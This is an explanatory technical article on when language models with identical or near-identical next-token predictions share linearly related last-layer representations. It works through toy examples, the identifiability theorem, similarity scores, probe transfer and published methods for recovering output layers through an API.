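# What next-token predictions reveal about a language model's last-layer representations

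## How the last layer produces next-token probabilities

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Models of the GPT type, the kind behind most chatbots, compute these probabilities from a single vector, the list of numbers in their last hidden layer. If two such models give nearly the same probabilities for every text, do their last layers also represent each text in nearly the same way?

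Some experiments suggest that the last-layer representations of different language models might be related by a simple map. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from one model's last-layer vectors to another's. The second model's output layer could sometimes generate text directly from the translated vectors. If two models' predictions agree exactly, their last layers must match up to an invertible linear map, under conditions that large language models can plausibly meet. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that if the predictions agree only nearly, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the last layers can still be far from any such match. Both mathematical results follow from the last step in computing next-token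 probabilities, which is short enough to do by hand.

### One prediction, worked through

Call the text read so far the context, x. The model cuts x into tokens, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The blog post *interpreting GPT* gives the sizes for the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model: each vector has 1,600 entries, and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. For the next token, only the vector at the last position of the text counts. After a final normalisation, which rescales it to a standard size, this vector is the final state, f(x). The number of its entries is the width, m. (Papers usually call f(x) the embedding, a word that elsewhere means the vectors at the model's input.)

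The output layer holds an unembedding vector g(y) for each of the k tokens y in the vocabulary, with the same width as f(x). The model computes a score for each token, called its logit, by taking the dot product f(x)·g(y), which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax then turns the k logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

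In a toy model of width 2 with a vocabulary of three tokens, the context "The cat sat on the" produces the final state (2, 1).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (2, 1) | 5 | 148.4 | 0.727 |
| sofa | (1, 2) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.268 |
| moon | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.005 |

The logit of "mat" is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, and its probability is 148.4 divided by the total, 204.0. Its logit is 1 higher than that of "sofa", so it is e (about 2.7) times as likely. In general, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the total cancels out of the ratio.

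### The family of models

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied all models that end in this way. In symbols,

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The shorthand p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)) leaves out the total. The formula puts no restriction on how a model computes f. Two models can have different architectures and different numbers of layers and still both belong to the family. In a GPT-style model, f is the whole network up to the last layer and g is simply a lookup table.

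Real models depart from the formula in small ways, but they can be rewritten to fit it. Some add a fixed number, a bias, to each token's logit. Appending a constant 1 to every final state and each token's bias to its unembedding vector makes the bias part of the dot product and adds one dimension. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) does this for GPT-J, an open model with such a bias. Many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight after normalising. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) moves that weight into the unembedding vectors, which leaves the logits unchanged.

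Many classifiers belong to the family too. In an image classifier, labels take the place of tokens, f is the network up to the layer before the logits, and g(y) is the set of final-layer weights for label y. Nielsen and colleagues also include BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Researchers can conveniently test a claim about the whole family on small image classifiers. These experiments are an imperfect substitute for experiments on language models, because GPT-2 has about thirty times as many tokens as dimensions, while an image classifier may well have fewer labels than dimensions.

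### Why researchers centre the logits

Adding the same vector c to every unembedding vector leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged for every context. For a context x, it adds the same amount, f(x)·c, to each logit. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, exp(f(x)·c), which cancels.

In the toy model, subtracting (1, 1) from each unembedding vector gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). This lowers each logit by 3, from 5, 4 and 0 to 2, 1 and −3, but leaves the probabilities at 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. So predictions can at best reveal the differences between unembedding vectors, not their absolute positions, and two models with identical predictions could have raw logits that are arbitrarily far apart. To remove this ambiguity, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, choose the shift that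 makes the unembedding vectors sum to zero. The logits for each context then also sum to zero, as 2, 1 and −3 do, and are called centred logits.

Commercial interfaces to language models usually return log-probabilities rather than logits (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, 2025). In any given context, the two differ by the same constant for every token, so anyone with the log-probabilities of the entire vocabulary can subtract their average to get the centred logits. In the toy model, the log-probabilities are −0.318, −1.318 and −5.318. Their average is −2.318, and subtracting it gives back 2, 1 and −3.

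### Nearly equal predictions and the training loss

The usual measure of how far one model's predictions lie from another's is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single context, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token, and average these logarithms using the first model's probabilities as weights. Then average over contexts:

d_KL(p, p′) = average over x of Σ p(y | x) · log[ p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ],

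with the inner sum over tokens. The result is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

Suppose a second model gives "mat", "sofa" and "moon" the probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 after the same context. The KL divergence from the toy model to this one is 0.0030. In the other direction it is 0.0035, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The second model makes "moon" twice as likely as the toy model does, a far larger relative disagreement than the one over "mat". This adds little to the first divergence because each token's log ratio is weighted by the toy model's probability for that token, which is very low for "moon".

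KL divergence matters here mainly because training reduces it. Language models train on cross-entropy, the average of −log p′(y | x) over the tokens that actually follow. Suppose the first model, p, generates the data. The second model's cross-entropy on that data is the average of −log p′(y | x), and the first model's is the average of −log p(y | x). The second model's cross-entropy minus the first's is the average of log p(y | x) − log p′(y | x) over tokens drawn from p, which is d_KL(p, p′). In the example, the two cross-entropies are 0.6133 and 0.6103, and the difference is again 0.0030. Training a model on text that another model generated therefore reduces, on average, the KL divergence between them. If this were enough to align the last layers, ordinary training would align them without any extra step.

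### What it means for a representation to be identifiable

Statisticians call a model identifiable if no two different settings of its parameters give the same distribution. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense. Roeder and colleagues give the example of swapping two neurons in a hidden layer along with all their connections, which changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes.

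Comparing the functions f and g instead of the weights removes this problem, but different pairs of functions can still produce the same logits. If we double the first coordinate of the toy model's final state, giving (4, 1), and halve the first coordinate of each unembedding vector, giving (1, 1), (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), the logits are still 5, 4 and 0. More generally, we can multiply the final states by any invertible matrix without changing the logits, as long as we multiply the unembedding vectors by the inverse of its transpose. Picozzi (2026) makes the same point in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, saying that a model's behaviour does not determine a particular coordinate system for its activations.

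The useful definition is therefore weaker. Marconato and colleagues state it in general form, using a relation that specifies which models count as equivalent. A family of models is identifiable up to that relation if any two members with the same predictions are equivalent under it. How informative this is depends on how strict the relation is, since every family would be identifiable if all models counted as equivalent. Under suitable conditions, the family above is identifiable up to a relation as strict as the doubling example allows. According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), perfect training would give a GPT-class model the same last-layer representations every time, "up to some unknown linear transformation". However, the definition applies only when predictions are exactly equal, which practically never happens with two separately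 trained models.

### Scoring how close two last layers are to a linear match

A fair score for comparing last layers must ignore differences that cannot be detected from predictions, but distances between last-layer vectors depend on such differences. Picozzi compared ten models by checking whether they rank pairs of contexts by distance in the same order. The mean rank agreement was 0.88 for distances between predictions and only 0.61 for distances between last-layer vectors. Part of that gap could come from the choice of coordinates. When Picozzi changed the coordinates at random without changing the models' behaviour, agreement fell for the last-layer vectors but stayed the same for the predictions.

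Mean canonical correlation avoids the difficulty. It compares the final states of both models on the same contexts. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation across contexts between coordinates along one direction in each model. The next is the highest correlation for a new pair of directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated with those of earlier pairs, and so on until all m dimensions are used. The score is the average of the m correlations. It equals 1 when the two sets of states are linearly related, up to a constant shift, and 0 when they are entirely uncorrelated. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either model's states does not change the score.

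Here are the final states of three imaginary models of width 2 on four contexts.

| Context | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−4, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Model B's first coordinate is three times A's first plus A's second, and its second coordinate is A's second. This relation is linear and invertible, so the score is 1, even though B looks quite unlike A. Model C uses the same four points as A, but with contexts 3 and 4 swapped. The first coordinates of A and C agree on every context, so their correlation is 1. The second coordinates agree on contexts 1 and 2 but have opposite signs on 3 and 4, so their correlation is 0. The score is 0.5. No matrix turns A into C, because it would have to keep the points of contexts 1 and 2 fixed. Only the identity matrix does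 that, and it does not swap the other two points.

Roeder and colleagues warn that the score can be misleadingly high in wide networks, because most of the variation in a learned representation lies in a few dimensions and the many noisy ones left over can produce high correlations by chance. They therefore keep only the directions in which each model's vectors vary most before computing the correlations, a procedure known as SVCCA.

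### Why interpretability researchers care

Much research on the internals of language models relies on linear probes. These are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the entries in a model's internal vector, add a constant, and use the result to predict a concept, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers also look for concept directions, which are vectors they can add to a model's activations to change its behavior. They find these probes and directions in one model at a time, and the findings may not hold in another model that behaves similarly.

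A linear match between last layers would justify the assumption there. If f(x) = A f′(x) for some matrix A, a probe with weights w on the first model gives the same output as a probe with weights Aᵀw on the second. Without a linear match, the second model may have no equivalent probe. Suppose that in the table above, contexts 1 and 3 contain true statements and contexts 2 and 4 contain false ones. In model A, the sign of the second coordinate separates them. In model C, the true statements are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the false ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line divides the two groups, so a linear probe cannot separate them, even though the representations still contain all the information.

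In practice, probes trained on one model often work on others. Picozzi's probe for eight semantic categories reached an accuracy of 0.66 on other models, compared with 0.72 within a model and 0.125 by chance. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, took a direction that makes chat models refuse requests and transferred it between models from five families, using linear maps fitted on unlabelled prompts. With maps fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred direction had on average 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%, while random directions had almost no effect. These directions come from layers well before the last, where the formula for p(y | x) does not directly apply. The results are good evidence that different models' representations are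 often linearly related, but they don't show whether similar predictions are the reason.

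## What identical predictions imply about the last layer

The linear identifiability theorem applies to two models that have the same width and vocabulary and give every token the same probability after every context. If one of them meets a condition on how its vectors are spread out, a single invertible matrix A turns one model's final states into the other's. The two models' unembedding vectors are also related, by a transformation that exactly compensates for A.

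To write it in symbols, pick any token y₀ as a reference point, called the pivot, and let g̃(y) = g(y) − g(y₀) be the difference between a token's unembedding vector and the pivot's. In the 2026 version by Nielsen and colleagues, the two models make identical predictions if and only if some invertible matrix A gives

f(x) = A f′(x) and g̃(y) = A⁻ᵀ g̃′(y)

for every context x and token y, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. Roeder and colleagues proved only that equal predictions imply a linear match. They also stated the second half for the unembedding vectors themselves. That cannot hold in general, because adding one vector to all of them leaves the predictions unchanged, so later versions use differences.

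The theorem grew out of nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering hidden sources from a scrambled mixture of them. Roeder and colleagues say the closest earlier result is a 2018 theorem by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, which showed that certain two-way classifiers recover the hidden sources up to an affine map. Khemakhem and colleagues published a similar theorem for conditional energy-based models in 2020, at about the same time as Roeder and colleagues.

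### Why there must be more tokens than dimensions

The first model must satisfy the diversity condition. Its final states must span all m dimensions, meaning that weighted sums of them can produce every vector of width m. The differences g̃(y) must also span all m dimensions.

A vocabulary of k tokens yields at most k − 1 independent differences, because the pivot's own difference is zero. The condition therefore requires at least m + 1 tokens. The toy model has just enough, with width 2 and the three tokens "mat", "sofa" and "moon". Without "sofa", a prediction would show only that the logit of "mat" exceeds that of "moon" by 5. For a final state (a, b), this means 2a + b = 5, which (2, 1), (0, 5) and (2.5, 0) all satisfy. A second model's final state could be a different solution in each context, so no single matrix would have to relate the two models' final states.

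The final states must span the space for a similar reason. If their second coordinate were always 0, the second coordinates of the unembedding vectors would never affect a logit, so we could not infer them from the predictions.

Language models usually have more tokens than the condition on the differences requires. Roeder and colleagues argue that the condition is mild, since vectors that start from random values will almost never be exactly linearly dependent. Training can still leave some directions unused, even when there are enough tokens.

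In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues also required the differences between final states to span all m dimensions. Many models, including GPT-2, fail this requirement because they use LayerNorm, a type of normalisation that subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry. This confines the vectors to a subspace of m − 1 dimensions. Adding a learned bias vector afterwards moves them off that subspace, so the final states can span m dimensions. But the bias cancels when one final state is subtracted from another, so the differences remain within m − 1 dimensions. The 2026 version drops the extra requirement, which the proof does not need.

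### The proof, with numbers

The toy model and its doubled version can serve as the two models. After "The cat sat on the", the first model's final state is (2, 1) and the second's is (4, 1). The unembedding vectors of "mat", "sofa" and "moon" are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0) in the first model and (1, 1), (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) in the second.

The log-ratio between the probabilities of token y and the pivot is the difference between their logits, f(x)·g̃(y), because the softmax total cancels. Since the two models' predictions are equal,

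f(x)·g̃(y) = f′(x)·g̃′(y)

for every context and token. With "moon" as the pivot, both sides equal 5 for "mat" and 4 for "sofa".

One such equation cannot determine the m entries of f(x), but m of them can. By the diversity condition, there are m tokens whose differences g̃(y) are linearly independent. Make these differences the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences for the same tokens the columns of L′. The m equations then become

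Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

L is invertible because its columns are independent, so

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ.

A depends only on unembedding vectors, so it is the same for every context. In the example, Lᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and L′ᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 2), so A is the diagonal matrix diag(0.5, 1). Multiplying by A halves the first coordinate, which undoes the doubling.

This step is the main reason the theorem is true. The entries of Lᵀ f(x) are the log-ratios of m tokens' probabilities to the pivot's probability. A final state is therefore a linear re-encoding of m numbers that can be calculated from the predictions, and the final states of two models with the same predictions can differ only in that encoding. The theorem does not show how either network computed its final state.

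To show that A is invertible, we can choose m contexts whose final states in the first model are linearly independent. Let N be the matrix whose columns are these states, and let N′ be the matrix whose columns are the second model's final states for the same contexts. Then N = A N′. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor, and N has full rank, so A and N′ do too. A is therefore invertible, and the second model's final states also span all m dimensions, although the theorem assumed diversity only for the first model.

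For the unembedding vectors, write the equation f(x)·g̃(y) = f′(x)·g̃′(y) for all m contexts at once:

Nᵀ g̃(y) = N′ᵀ g̃′(y).

Since N′ = A⁻¹N, the right-hand side equals Nᵀ A⁻ᵀ g̃′(y). Cancelling the invertible matrix Nᵀ gives g̃(y) = A⁻ᵀ g̃′(y). In the example, A⁻ᵀ is diag(2, 1), which maps the g̃′(y) values (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) to the corresponding g̃(y) values (2, 1) and (1, 2).

Conversely, if the two relations hold, then f(x)·g̃(y) = f′(x)ᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g̃′(y) = f′(x)·g̃′(y), so the two models have the same logit differences and therefore the same probabilities.

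Nielsen and colleagues also prove that A does not depend on the choice of pivot or of the m tokens. If two matrices both map f′(x) to f(x) for every context x, they agree on all the vectors f′(x). Because these vectors span the whole space, the two matrices are equal.

### What predictions leave open

The theorem allows any invertible matrix, including one that badly distorts the geometry of the last layer. For example, the final states (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity, a common measure of how similar two representations are, of 0.71. Multiplying all final states by diag(1, 10) and dividing the second coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, but the two states become (1, 0) and (1, 10). Their cosine similarity falls to about 0.10, and the length of the second state grows from about 1.4 to about 10.

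Nearest neighbours can change as well. The state at (1, 0) is closer to (1, 1) than to a third state at (3, 0) before the stretch, but closer to (3, 0) afterwards. Predictions also do not determine what a single coordinate represents. If the first coordinate tracks the language of a text, an invertible change can replace it with the sum of the first two coordinates. The resulting model may then have no coordinate that tracks language.

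Other properties, such as whether two lines are parallel, stay the same under every invertible linear map. Marconato and colleagues use such properties to study a well-known regularity in language models, in which the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". They prove that, under suitable conditions, linear properties like this one hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them.

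A linear probe can also read the same information from both models, since weights w on the first give the same output as weights Aᵀw on the second. Steering vectors, which are concept directions that researchers add to a model's state, transform differently. Adding v to the first model's final state has the same effect as adding A⁻¹v to the second's. The dot product between w and v is therefore the same in both models, but the cosine between them need not be. If a probe's weights and a steering vector point in nearly the same direction in one model's last layer, that may be due only to the layer's coordinates.

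This guarantee is only that corresponding probes exist, and training may not find them in both models. Researchers often penalise large weights when they train a probe. After the stretch by diag(1, 10), a weight of 1 on the second coordinate has the same effect as a weight of 10 had before, so the same penalty favours a different probe.

### Recovering output layers through an API

An outsider who can see only a model's predictions faces the same ambiguity. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to extract a commercial model's output layer, up to an unknown m × m matrix, through its API, the interface customers use to send it text.

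Let W be the matrix whose k rows are the unembedding vectors, so that the logits for a context are W f(x). Suppose an attacker sends the model more than m different prompts and collects the logits as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W H, where the columns of H are the final states. The rank of Q cannot exceed m, however many prompts the attacker sends, so the point at which the rank stops growing reveals the width. The singular value decomposition of Q then yields W G for some unknown invertible matrix G, which plays the role of A in the theorem. Further prompts cannot reveal G, because the output layer W G combined with the final states G⁻¹ f(x) gives the same logits.

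Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models, whose weights they could check. For five of them, the estimated width was within 1 of the true value. After fitting the best G, the typical error in the recovered weights was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised output layer. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which appeared to have 757 dimensions but has 768. Higher-precision arithmetic showed that the model uses all 768, though about a dozen contribute very little. These measurements are also a rough check of the diversity condition, since the rank of Q is less than m if either the final states or the unembedding vectors fail to span the space.

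Commercial APIs returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but some let customers add a bonus to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers could work out all the logits by using this bonus to lift a few tokens at a time into the top group. They extracted the entire output layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI had approved the extraction. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

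Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed a similar method at the same time and estimated the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They also found that once an outsider has collected m independent sets of logits, where m is the model's width, every further set is a weighted sum of them. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the probabilities of about 4,096 tokens then determine all the others. They estimate that this reduces the number of API calls needed for one complete prediction from 25,000 to 800.

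An outsider who knows W G can also solve for G⁻¹ f(x) in any context whose logits are known. The outsider could therefore use log-probabilities alone to build an exact counterpart of any linear probe that the model's owner could build on the final states. To measure cosines between the final states, however, the outsider would need to know more about G.

### How final normalisation narrows the ambiguity

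The theorem places no restriction on the function f, but the final normalisation in real language models does. A common method, RMS normalisation, gives every vector the same length, so the final states lie on a sphere if we treat the learned weights that follow as part of the unembedding vectors. Multiplying by diag(1, 10) would stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid. If the contexts are numerous and varied enough, the only matrices that keep all the states on the sphere are orthogonal ones, which rotate and reflect the space without stretching it. Identical predictions from two models that use RMS normalisation therefore fix the lengths of the final states and the cosines between them.

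The output layer maps the sphere of final states to an ellipsoid of logits, and the ellipsoid's shape reveals how W stretches space. Carlini and colleagues used this to recover W up to an orthogonal matrix, which leaves about m²/2 unknown numbers instead of m². They also proved that no attack based on predictions alone can do better, because one can rotate every hidden vector in a transformer and adjust the weights that act on it without changing the outputs. This works because rotating a vector and then normalising it gives the same result as normalising it first.

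Fitting the ellipsoid takes about m²/2 sets of logits, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of m. Carlini and colleagues did it for Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* reports an accurate fit for a smaller model, with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. The estimated stretches were slightly too small because normalisation layers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. This constant leaves the final states just inside the sphere. Going from a width of 64 to 4,096 would multiply the computing time by almost 70 billion, so an outsider cannot use this method on a production model. Anyone with the weights can compute the cosines directly.

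The cosines depend on where in the network one measures them. After the learned weights have multiplied the normalised vector, the cosines depend on those weights, which one cannot separate from the unembedding vectors using predictions alone.

### Which differences a similarity score should ignore

Applying an invertible linear map to a representation does not change its mean canonical correlation with another. But Kornblith and colleagues argued in 2019, as Nielsen and colleagues recount, that a similarity score should ignore only orthogonal transformations, because the relative sizes of activations matter for a task and because gradient descent, the usual training method, behaves the same way in rotated coordinates.

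Stretching a model's final states changes how gradient descent behaves when someone trains a new linear classifier on them. If stretching makes one coordinate ten times as large, the gradient for its weight is also ten times as large, and each change in that weight has ten times the effect on the output. The classifier therefore learns from that coordinate a hundred times as fast. Two models with the same predictions could behave differently in further training, and a similarity score that ignores stretching would not reflect this difference.

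A similarity score that ignores differences due to any invertible linear map also needs data from many contexts. For any two sets of m independent vectors, some matrix maps one set to the other, so a perfect linear match on m or fewer contexts is no evidence of similarity. An orthogonal match on the same contexts would be informative, because it requires all the distances between vectors to agree.

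Nielsen and colleagues start from the predictions instead. To measure only what predictions determine, a score must ignore every change that leaves the predictions the same, including stretching in the general family. The researchers do not claim that this approach is right for every purpose, and they regard the best way to measure similarity as an open question.

Canonical correlation ignores too much by their own criterion. In the theorem, the matrix for the final states determines the one for the unembedding differences, but canonical correlation allows any matrix for each. Doubling the toy model's final states but not its unembedding vectors still gives a perfect score for both sets of vectors, yet the logits become 10, 8 and 0, and the probability of "mat" rises from 0.727 to 0.881. A perfect score on both sets is therefore necessary for identical predictions but not sufficient.

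The objection is weaker for models with RMS normalisation. When two such models make identical predictions on sufficiently varied contexts, an orthogonal matrix maps one model's normalised final states to the other's, so the states would also match perfectly under the kind of score that Kornblith and colleagues recommend.

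## When directions go unused or models differ in size

The linear identifiability theorem assumes that two models have equal width and that at least one has final states and unembedding differences that span all m dimensions. Without these assumptions, two models can make identical predictions even though no matrix turns one model's final states into the other's. Marconato and colleagues showed that, in general, predictions still determine one part of each final state up to an invertible linear map but don't constrain the rest.

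### A direction that no token uses

The toy vocabulary of "mat", "sofa" and "moon" gives only two independent unembedding differences, so any model of width 3 with this vocabulary has at least one direction that doesn't affect its predictions. If the unembedding vectors are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0), the third coordinate of a final state has no effect on any logit. Models 1 and 2 below use these vectors, and Model 3 uses the original vectors of width 2.

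| Context | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Logits in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1, 2, 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 4) | (1, 1) | 3, 3, 0 |
| 4 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 2, 1, 0 |

Model 2's third coordinate is the square of Model 1's, and no matrix can map Model 1's states to Model 2's. In Model 1, the state for context 3 is the sum of the states for contexts 1 and 2. A matrix would preserve this relation, but in Model 2 the states for contexts 1 and 2 sum to (1, 1, 2), while the state for context 3 is (1, 1, 4).

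The square is arbitrary, since any function of the context in the unused coordinate would leave the predictions unchanged. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to the unused coordinate in their own example. A probe on Model 1 can use the third coordinate to distinguish context 1 from context 4. Model 3 lacks this coordinate and has the same final state for both contexts, so no probe on it can distinguish them.

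### The part that predictions determine

The unused direction may not be a coordinate axis, so the general definition uses projections. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the point in the subspace nearest to the vector. Let F be the space that the final states span, and G the space that the unembedding differences g̃(y) span. Any component of a final state that is perpendicular to G does not affect the predictions, and neither does any component of an unembedding difference that is perpendicular to F.

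Let U be the projection of G onto F, and V the projection of F onto G. These two subspaces always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. If P projects vectors onto U and Q projects them onto V, then

f(x)·g̃(y) = (P f(x))·(Q g̃(y)),

so the predictions depend only on P f(x) and Q g̃(y).

In Model 1, the final states span all three dimensions and the unembedding differences span the plane of the first two coordinates, so U and V are both that plane and the effective complexity is 2. In other models, U and V can differ. In a model of width 2, if all the final states are multiples of (1, 0) and all the unembedding differences are multiples of (1, 1), then U is the horizontal axis, V is the diagonal, and the effective complexity is 1.

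Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and there are matrices A and B such that

P f(x) = A P′ f′(x) and Q g̃(y) = B Q′ g̃′(y)

for every context x and token y. A must map U′ invertibly onto U, B must map V′ invertibly onto V, and AᵀB must equal P′Q′. When both models have the same width and use every dimension, all four projections are the identity. The last requirement then becomes AᵀB = I, so B is the inverse transpose of A, as in the full-span theorem.

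For Models 1 and 3, A is the 3 × 2 matrix that appends a zero. It turns Model 3's state for context 3, (1, 1), into (1, 1, 0), which is the projection of Model 1's state (1, 1, 2) onto the plane.

Marconato and colleagues prove that two models with the same vocabulary make identical predictions if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. The proof follows the same steps as before but replaces each inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which undoes a matrix on the subspace where that is possible. The proof needs no diversity condition or assumption about widths.

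### Models of different widths

Anyone with a model's predictions can calculate its effective complexity, which is the rank of the table that lists, for every context and token, the log-ratio between the token's probability and the pivot's. Carlini and colleagues estimated essentially this number when they measured the widths of commercial models through an API.

Two models with identical predictions therefore have the same effective complexity. The largest version of GPT-2 has a width of 1,600, and the smallest has a width of 768. The large model could match the small one's predictions exactly only if it used at most 768 of its dimensions. Its predictions would then carry no information about the final states in the other 832 or more. Carlini and colleagues' measurements suggest that real models use nearly all their dimensions, though they use some only slightly. Most pairs of real models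 with different widths therefore probably cannot make exactly the same predictions.

The theorem is more clearly useful for describing ideal training. If two models of any widths both reproduced the true distribution of text, they would make the same predictions and so be extended-linearly equivalent. Marconato and colleagues point out that models of any width may be unable to reach this ideal, because softmax gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability and some sequences never occur in real text. They also require both models to have the same vocabulary, but suggest that a similar result might hold for the tokens that two vocabularies share.

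### Properties that all such models share

Under the full-span theorem, two unembedding differences are parallel either in every model with the same predictions or in none. When some directions go unused, this holds only for the differences' projections onto V. Suppose the third coordinate of every final state is 0, "easy" minus "easiest" is (1, 1, 0), and "lucky" minus "luckiest" is (2, 2, 5). These differences are not parallel, but their projections onto the first two coordinates are. Another model with the same predictions could have (2, 2, 0) as the second difference, making the full vectors parallel.

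To prove the weaker statement, call the two differences u and v. Their projections onto V are parallel if Qu = rQv for some nonzero number r. Marconato and colleagues show that this is the case exactly when

log[ p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x) ] = r · log[ p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x) ]

for every context x. The left-hand side is f(x)·u and the right-hand side is r f(x)·v, so the equation holds for every context exactly when u − rv is perpendicular to all the final states. Since u − rv lies in G, and V is the projection of the final states' span onto G, this is the same as Q(u − rv) = 0. The equation contains only probabilities. If it is true of one model, it is true of every model with the same predictions.

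The other main property concerns what happens when a question follows a text. Let s be a text and q the question "Is the text written in English?". In the simplest case, a model represents the question linearly if

log[ p(yes | s, q) / p(no | s, q) ] = w·f(s) + b

for every text s, with fixed weights w and a fixed number b. A linear probe on the final state before the question can then predict how the model will answer. Such a probe recovers the model's own answer, which may be wrong, whereas researchers usually train probes on labels that people have checked.

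For questions with more possible answers, the definition uses the subspace spanned by the differences between the answers' unembedding vectors. On this subspace, the final state after the question must be a linear function of the final state before it, plus a constant. Marconato and colleagues prove that if the subspace for the answers lies within V and the weights applied to f(s) lie within U, then either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do. A model that meets the diversity condition satisfies both requirements.

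Their proof uses pseudo-inverses, but a shorter argument works for a yes-or-no question. Since U is the projection of G onto the span of the final states, any w in U has the same dot product with every final state as some vector in G. That vector is a weighted sum of unembedding differences, so w·f(s) is a weighted sum of log-ratios between next-token probabilities after s. The equation therefore relates the model's predictions after the question to its predictions before it. Any other model with the same predictions also satisfies the equation, with its own weights.

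The table of toy models shows why w must lie in U. Suppose that after some question, the log-ratio between two answers equals Model 1's third coordinate, which is 1 for context 1 and 0 for context 4. Model 1 represents this question linearly, with w = (0, 0, 1). Model 3 could give the same answers, because it can compute them once the question is in its input. But no probe on its final states before the question could predict those answers, since the states are identical for the two contexts.

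Marconato and colleagues derive two more properties from this one. The first is that the log-ratio of the probabilities of "Rome" and "Roma" as the next word may track how the model would answer if asked whether the text is in English or Italian. The second is linear probing in the sense above. They also define a steering property, in which adding a vector to the final state changes the answer to one question but not the answers to certain others.

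The theorems don't explain why language models have linear properties. They apply equally to meaningless strings, whose unembedding differences could also be parallel. Experiments also often find more parallelism than the theory guarantees. Researchers typically plot vectors along the directions in which they vary most, so large, arbitrary components outside U and V would dominate the plots and hide any parallel lines. Because the lines are often visible, Marconato and colleagues infer that these components are small in trained models. Perhaps the models happen to meet the diversity condition, or perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm tends to keep these components small even though the predictions don't require it.

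### The effect of GPT-2's final LayerNorm

GPT-2's final LayerNorm breaks the 2025 form of the diversity condition, because differences between final states always miss one dimension. LayerNorm's learned weights determine which one. After centring a vector, LayerNorm rescales it to length √m, as *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) explains. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight γⱼ and adds a learned offset βⱼ. If x̂ⱼ is the entry after rescaling, the final state has entries

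fⱼ(x) = γⱼ x̂ⱼ + βⱼ.

The x̂ⱼ sum to zero. Dividing each entry of the final state by its weight and adding up the results therefore gives

Σ fⱼ(x)/γⱼ = Σ βⱼ/γⱼ = c,

where c is the same for every context. All the final states lie on one hyperplane, which the weights tilt, as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes. For the difference between two final states, the same sum is c − c = 0, so every such difference is perpendicular to the vector with entries 1/γⱼ.

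In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues nevertheless named GPT-2 as a model that easily meets the diversity condition because it has far more tokens than dimensions. That supports the half of the condition about unembedding vectors, but GPT-2 does not meet the half about final states.

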